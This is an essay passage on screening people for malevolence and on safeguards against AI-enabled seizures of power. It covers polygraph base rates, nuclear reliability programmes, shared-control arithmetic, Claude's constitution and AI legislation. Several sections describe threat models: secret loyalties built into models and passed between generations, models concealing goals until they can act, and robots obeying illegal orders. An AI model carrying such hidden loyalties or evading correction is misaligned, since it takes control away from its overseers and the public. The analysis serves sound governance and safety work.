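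The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) contains a similar calculation for a workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90 (1 would be perfect and 0.5 no better than guessing), which is higher than the council expected real polygraphs to achieve. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. Examiners can cut that number to 39, but then 8 spies pass. The second setting is nearly useless for finding spies, even though it classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly.

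The council found that the number of false alarms per spy depends much more on the base rate (the share of spies in the group) than on the test's accuracy or pass mark. In a group of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, at least 83 per cent of those who failed the same test would be guilty. Malevolence lies between these cases. If its base rate is about 4.5 per cent, it is 45 times as common as spying in the council's example, so screening for it is much more practical. But most people with strong dark traits would never try to seize power or torture anyone. If the aim is to find those who would, the base rate may be much closer to that of spies.

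Polygraphs also show that people can manipulate some physical measurements. The National Research Council noted that people can deliberately alter every bodily response the machine records, and that some had fooled examiners in laboratory studies. There was also evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react in ways that look deceptive. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph examinations while he was selling secrets to the Soviet Union.

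A test that beats guesswork can still do more harm than good if it drives away good staff, or if managers trust it so much that they relax other precautions. The council therefore rejected the argument that an imperfect polygraph test is better than none. Supporters of screening for malevolence can make the same argument, since organisations already judge people's characters by much vaguer methods. The council did think polygraphs might deter some wrongdoing and produce some confessions, mainly because people believe in them. These benefits seem less relevant to malevolence, because people can't choose to stop being callous the way they can choose not to spy, though a feared test might discourage some bad candidates from applying.

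The council advised agencies using polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It also warned that polygraphs, unlike many medical screening tests, have no more accurate follow-up test. In October 2006, the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began requiring a specific cause for polygraph screening, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

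### Nuclear weapons

People who handle nuclear weapons are perhaps the closest parallel to those who might control a dangerous AI. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets mandatory procedures for vetting them. Under this programme, commanders constantly assess their staff, and the standards apply both on and off duty (Colón-Francia and Fortner, *AF improves its personnel reliability program*, 2014). The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2004) merged two older schemes, one of which required a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review every year.

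These programmes screen for unreliability of any kind, including drinking and illness, and don't depend on a test of malevolence. Their most useful feature for AI companies is probably repeated screening, because a yearly review may reveal that someone has changed, or behaved well only until he got the job.

It's hard to say how well these reliability programmes work. Nobody has launched an American nuclear weapon without authority, but this could be because the programmes removed the dangerous people, because there were hardly any to remove, or because the weapons have coded locks and nobody may work on them alone. The president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, doesn't have to pass a reliability review.

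### Who would do the testing

A trusted test of malevolence would be a powerful political weapon. Althaus and Baumann worry that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. Soviet psychiatrists did something similar when they diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and locked them in hospitals. A false result would do more damage the more widely people trusted the test, which is a problem for the common-knowledge argument because it relies on widespread trust. That argument also depends on the test most in a country sliding into dictatorship, where the test would be least trustworthy.

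Whoever runs the test gains power too, and a manipulative person might well want the job. Testing the examiners leaves the same problem with whoever tests them. Having several independent examiners, publishing the method and letting candidates appeal would help. The National Research Council made a related suggestion that much of the research on lie detection go to bodies that don't do lie detection and have no stake in a particular technique.

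Testing may also be unfair, because people can't do much about having a callous temperament and may have behaved well despite it. Althaus and Baumann reply that employers already select for intelligence and other partly innate traits. They do, but failing a test for malevolence could mark someone as evil, which failing an aptitude test doesn't. *What is malevolence?* argues against demonising people with dark traits, partly because harsh labels make everyone reluctant to consider that someone might have them. It suggests thinking in probabilities, so that one might privately put a 30 per cent chance on someone having high levels of these traits without passing a permanent verdict on their character. An employer can do something like this by keeping results confidential, but that is hardly possible with politicians, since the point of testing them is to inform the public.

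Many of the people it is most important to screen can't be forced to take a test. A founder who controls his company's shares can ignore its board, and a dictator can kill anyone who tries to test him. Voters could demand that candidates take a test, but they rarely do, and Althaus and Baumann raise the "frightening possibility" that some voters want a moderately malevolent leader. Parties and companies may also find malevolent people useful, for instance as negotiators. A candidate with nothing to hide could volunteer for a trusted test and pressure rivals to do the same, much as some politicians publish their tax returns.

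Founders can occasionally be screened. Investors have some bargaining power while a company is young, and in the United States a company that wants classified contracts already has to get a security clearance for its most senior manager. But these checks need to happen early, because a successful founder can usually find another investor.

### Which posts, and what should follow a flag

Screening makes most sense for roles that someone else fills and that have plenty of good candidates. These roles include engineers who could copy or secretly alter a powerful model, people who write the principles it learns from, officials who supervise AI companies, and chief executives recruited from outside. They would also include the human overseer in a scheme like iterated distillation and amplification. Screening makes less sense for thousands of contractors who each rate a few of a model's answers,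 since none of them has much influence alone. Althaus and Baumann note that even a few companies or government departments using good tests would be valuable, so screening doesn't have to wait for general agreement.

For most of these posts, a flag should only prompt closer checks, and employers should exclude people for what those checks find, such as a history of threats, fraud or cruelty to subordinates. Even that may give current questionnaires too much credit, because a flag may reflect how honestly a candidate fills in forms more than it reflects his character. If better tests become available, a flag alone might be enough to reject a candidate for sole overseer of a very powerful AI. A 27 per cent chance that the overseer is malevolent would be intolerable, and an innocent candidate whom the employer quietly rejects loses only one job, which nobody has a right to.

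Passing the test should count for very little. In the illustrative example, 4.5 per cent of all applicants are malevolent. Among those who pass, the figure is about 1 per cent if the test works as designed, but about 3 per cent if faking halves the detection rate. An AI company that gave someone unsupervised control of a model because they had passed would probably be less safe than one that had never tested anyone.

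## Institutions and AI safeguards that do not depend on judging character

Term limits and independent courts restrain a president whether he is cruel or kind, so nobody has to judge his character. This is a considerable advantage when no reliable test of malevolence exists.

### Political reform

Althaus and Baumann suggested several political measures alongside better tests. They wanted a strong norm against letting highly malevolent people lead, even when a ruthless leader would serve the interests of a company or country. They favoured promoting democracy, which plausibly selects more trustworthy leaders, and political stability, because revolutions seem to give malevolent people a chance to gain power. They thought less polarised politics would make it harder for such people to rise, and that electoral reform might reduce polarisation. They also suggested putting more women in leadership,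 because dark traits are more common among men.

The norm still requires people to recognise a malevolent candidate. The other measures would help even without that, but it's unclear how much. An average difference between men and women is weak evidence about the particular women who win a contest that rewards ruthlessness. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* discusses an argument for proportional representation, that a party that calls all its rivals evil will have trouble finding coalition partners. Yet Weimar Germany elected its parliament by proportional representation, and the combined vote share of the Nazis and Communists rose from 13 per cent in 1928 to 56 per cent in 1933.

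Althaus and Baumann also mention, in a footnote, that a hereditary monarch or a citizen chosen by lot is as likely to be malevolent as anyone else. Choosing leaders in either way might be an improvement if competition for office favours ruthless people. But a good selection procedure should do better than chance, and voters can't remove a cruel monarch.

They conceded that people have probably already adopted many of the best political remedies, such as democracy, the separation of powers, and checks and balances. But all of these rely on people to carry them out. A court's ruling against a president matters only if officials and soldiers obey the court instead of him, and AI could eventually replace those officials and soldiers.

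### Coups without helpers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. This AI would surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

One danger is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Suppose that, during an international crisis, a government replaces soldiers with robots and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. If the head of state then gives an illegal order, some of the robots may carry it out. Forethought proposes training such systems to follow the law and arranging command so that nobody directs enough of them to stage a coup. Orders could pass down through human officers as they do now, or large operations could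 require several officials to agree, perhaps with a court able to veto them.

It is hard to specify how an AI should follow the law, because someone has to interpret the law. If the AI defers to what the people who wrote its instructions privately meant, they gain a great deal of hidden power. If it defers to a court, the court could stage a coup, since perfectly deferential robots would obey judges who baselessly declared themselves the government, whereas human soldiers would ignore them. If the AI interprets the text itself, someone may find a loophole. Forethought doesn't settle on any of these options, and mainly recommends testing systems on an enormous number of strange cases before anyone relies on them.

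An AI could also have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. The head of an AI company who had replaced most of his staff with obedient AI systems could order them to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models without any other human knowing. Each generation could pass it on to the next, and an army could eventually buy a model that has it. Researchers have already built experimental models that conceal a goal until they have a chance to act on it.

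Forethought recommends guarding against secret loyalties with independent auditors who can inspect a model's inner workings, its training data and the code that produced it. It also recommends that companies divide development among separate teams, so that nobody controls all of it, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. Using several suppliers would achieve little if they all designed their products with the same company's AI. Auditing could also fail, because a company far ahead of everyone else may be able to hide a loyalty in ways that outsiders don't know how to detect.

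A few executives or officials might also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover or develop weapons that nobody else can match. The remedy is to share access, but how widely depends on what the AI can do. Forethought would make strategic skill generally available and give hacking ability first to the people who defend critical systems. AI research ability should go to a company's employees and auditors, so they can detect tampering. Military capabilities should not spread widely, but several government bodies should supervise them. Companies should also disclose what their models can do, including models they use only internally.

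Forethought admits that a leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove these safeguards first. It hopes that many potential coup leaders are opportunists, who would act if an easy chance arose but wouldn't work to create one. This seems less likely to be true of strategically malevolent people, who can spend years removing safeguards one at a time, with a plausible reason for each. The safeguards most useful against them are those that are hard to remove without someone else's consent.

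### Sharing control

Sharing control of a powerful AI can make malevolence more or less dangerous, depending on whether each person can act alone. Suppose each person has a 5 per cent chance of being malevolent, independently of the others. If any of *n* people can act alone, the chance that at least one is malevolent is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 23 per cent for five people. If three of the five must agree, malevolent people can act without anyone else's agreement only if there are at least three of them, and the chance of that is about 0.1 per cent.

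| Who controls the AI | Chance that malevolent people can use it as they like |
|---|---|
| One person | 5% |
| Five people, each able to act alone | 23% |
| Ten people, each able to act alone | 40% |
| Five people, three of whom must agree | 0.12% |
| The same five, but one person chose the other four | About 5% |

With five holders, requiring three to agree is about 200 times safer than letting each act alone. But most of this benefit disappears if one person appoints the rest. A malevolent chairman needs only two colleagues who are loyal, frightened or inattentive, even if neither is malevolent, so the risk is roughly the chance that he is malevolent. The holders' choices may also be linked if they all take advice from the same AI, since a secret loyalty in that AI could sway a majority at once.

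The benefit also shrinks quickly if malevolent people are good at getting onto the committee. If each member's chance of being malevolent is 20 per cent instead of 5, the chance of a malevolent majority rises 50-fold, from 0.12 per cent to 5.8 per cent. So screening and shared control work better together than either does alone.

If all five members must agree to shut down a dangerous system, one malevolent member can keep it running, and there is a 23 per cent chance that the group includes at least one. A sensible rule would let a few people stop the AI but require many to approve anything drastic.

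Formal votes can also fail because the people who hold them lack other kinds of power. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI used its legal power to remove the company's chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and within five days he was back and most of the directors were leaving. The episode shows that a board's power to dismiss a leader depends on whether staff and investors accept the dismissal, though it is not evidence about anyone's character or about who was right. In this case the staff had the power to refuse. If AI systems did most of their work, that power would pass to whoever controlled the systems.

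The same arithmetic bears on a long-running dispute about whether to restrict powerful AI to a few people or spread access to it. The rows in which anyone can act alone support restricting it, because if an AI could help one person kill millions, every additional user adds to the danger. But for many capabilities, other holders can resist a malevolent one. For example, a would-be dictator with a highly capable AI strategist is much less dangerous if his opponents have one too.

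A single national AI project could reduce racing between companies and make theft harder, but it would also leave the government with one supplier and nobody of similar ability to check its work. Forethought therefore opposes centralisation unless it's necessary to reduce other risks, and wants courts, legislators and ideally allied countries to oversee any project that goes ahead.

Access to advanced AI is spreading to some extent anyway. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best model that anyone can download about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. This makes it harder for one company to keep a capability to itself for long. A company's rules about misuse may also soon matter less, since people who run a model on their own machines can train it to ignore them. But the comparison leaves out models that companies use only internally,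 and people who can download a model may not have enough computing power to run millions of copies. Three months might also be a long time if AI were rapidly improving itself.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic tries to train into its Claude models. Claude is meant to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have traditionally needed, and to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks. The document lists helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society as one of seven things Claude must never do.

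This prohibition covers only flagrant cases. In other cases, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by means widely accepted as fair, whether elections, courts or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The listed examples of illegitimate conduct include building hidden loyalties into AI systems. If Claude is persuaded that helping one group gain outsized power would be good, it should suspect that someone has manipulated it.

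It's much less clear that any of this restrains the people who train Claude. If a thief steals the model, or a faction inside Anthropic bypasses the company's official procedures, Claude no longer has to support their efforts to control it. But if Anthropic decides through those procedures to retrain Claude or shut it down, Claude may object but must not lie, sabotage or escape to prevent it. Someone who gained control of the procedures without openly breaking them could therefore train a successor that lacked the prohibition. Askell and colleagues mention internal mechanisms meant to prevent the misuse of Claude through Anthropic's official channels, and hope to strengthen them, but don't explain how these mechanisms work.

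The rule against resisting is justified because training is unreliable, and a model with slightly wrong values might resist the people trying to correct it while believing that it was resisting tyrants. Protection against a malevolent person at the top of the company therefore has to come from outside the model, and the constitution provides little of it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi points out that the constitution leaves open who may change it or must approve changes. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for alignment and not a source of legal liability.

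The constitution also covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. The company told *Time* that it wouldn't necessarily train models for the US military on the same document. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, calls this an extraordinary admission, since the comparison between an AI's refusal and a soldier's matters most in military use.

### State laws

American state law now includes some outside checks on AI developers. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation,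 which is at most 0.2 per cent of such a company's revenue. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws overlap with Forethought's recommendations, but legislators wrote them mainly to address other disasters. California's definition of catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A secret loyalty does no such damage until someone uses it, so a developer could probably comply without looking for one. The Illinois audits may help more, depending on how much auditors get to see.

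Whistleblower protection is useful against a malevolent executive because it doesn't need his cooperation. But it relies on human employees who know what is going on, and there may be fewer of them as AI takes over their work. Forethought suggests that AI systems should alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. Askell and colleagues are more cautious, and for now they generally want Claude to raise concerns or decline to continue, because it often lacks context and someone could trick it into raising a false alarm.

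### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's contracts prohibited military use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of what happened. In January 2026 the defence secretary directed his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, and on 26 February Anthropic refused them. On 3 March the secretary formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. No American company had received this designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

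The courts have so far disagreed. In August, a federal court in California ruled largely in Anthropic's favour on free-speech grounds (Mealey's, *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a separate designation made under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, and Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

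Forethought had recommended contracts as a safeguard partly because a government can't change their terms on its own. That proved true, but the government could still punish the supplier. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued in court that the government could simply have declined to buy the model. It would still have been free to buy AI from a company with fewer conditions. A limit in one company's contract therefore offers little protection unless its competitors insist on the same limit or a legislature imposes it on all of them. Abiri concludes that only public institutions can provide this protection.

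The government's position also partly overlaps with Forethought's worries. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Any army that relies on AI has reason to care whether a private company could change how the AI behaves. Using several suppliers would reduce this risk without giving the government unlimited use of any of their models.

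### Whether malevolence needs governance work of its own

Most of these safeguards were designed without sadists in mind, and they would also help against an ambitious general with an ordinary personality. It is therefore reasonable to ask what work remains for specialists in malevolence.

Buhler suggested background checks, limiting sensitive information to highly trusted people, and ensuring that no one person could make crucial changes to an AI project alone. He had the impression that security specialists paid too little attention to bad actors inside the organisations that matter most. But he noted that effective altruists were already working, for other reasons, on many of the measures he listed. He wrote that it would be surprisingly convenient if that work also happened to be the best protection against malevolence.

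He gave other reasons for doubt besides the objection that ordinary security would stop many malevolent people anyway. Discussing how malevolent people could misuse AI might give them ideas. People who dislike spending money on unlikely disasters, however bad, may prefer to work on something else.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* has similar priorities and acknowledges that most of them aren't new. It especially emphasises preventing AI-enabled coups, and it favours information security and "compute governance", which means controlling who can obtain the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. It compares compute governance to restrictions on uranium, which slowed the spread of nuclear weapons; only nine countries have them today. It also favours keeping the largest computing centres out of autocracies, where a regime could seize them.

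These priorities partly conflict. Keeping chips and models away from dangerous regimes concentrates them in fewer places, mainly the United States, which makes a coup there more rewarding. This is one reason compute governance also needs safeguards against coups, and the essay treats protecting American democracy as crucial.

Considering malevolence probably changes the details of these measures more than it changes which measures are needed. An AI company worried only about carelessness might let its chief executive override a safety check in an emergency, because it assumes he also wants to avoid a disaster. A company that thought he might be malevolent would remove that override first.

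A cruel ruler could also gain power legally and then change the law, and an AI that follows the law would not stop him. For a world with superhuman AI, the fanaticism essay proposes a founding charter that prohibits anyone from deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. The charter would limit a malevolent ruler even if no one had identified him as malevolent beforehand. But other people would need to keep enough power to enforce it against him.
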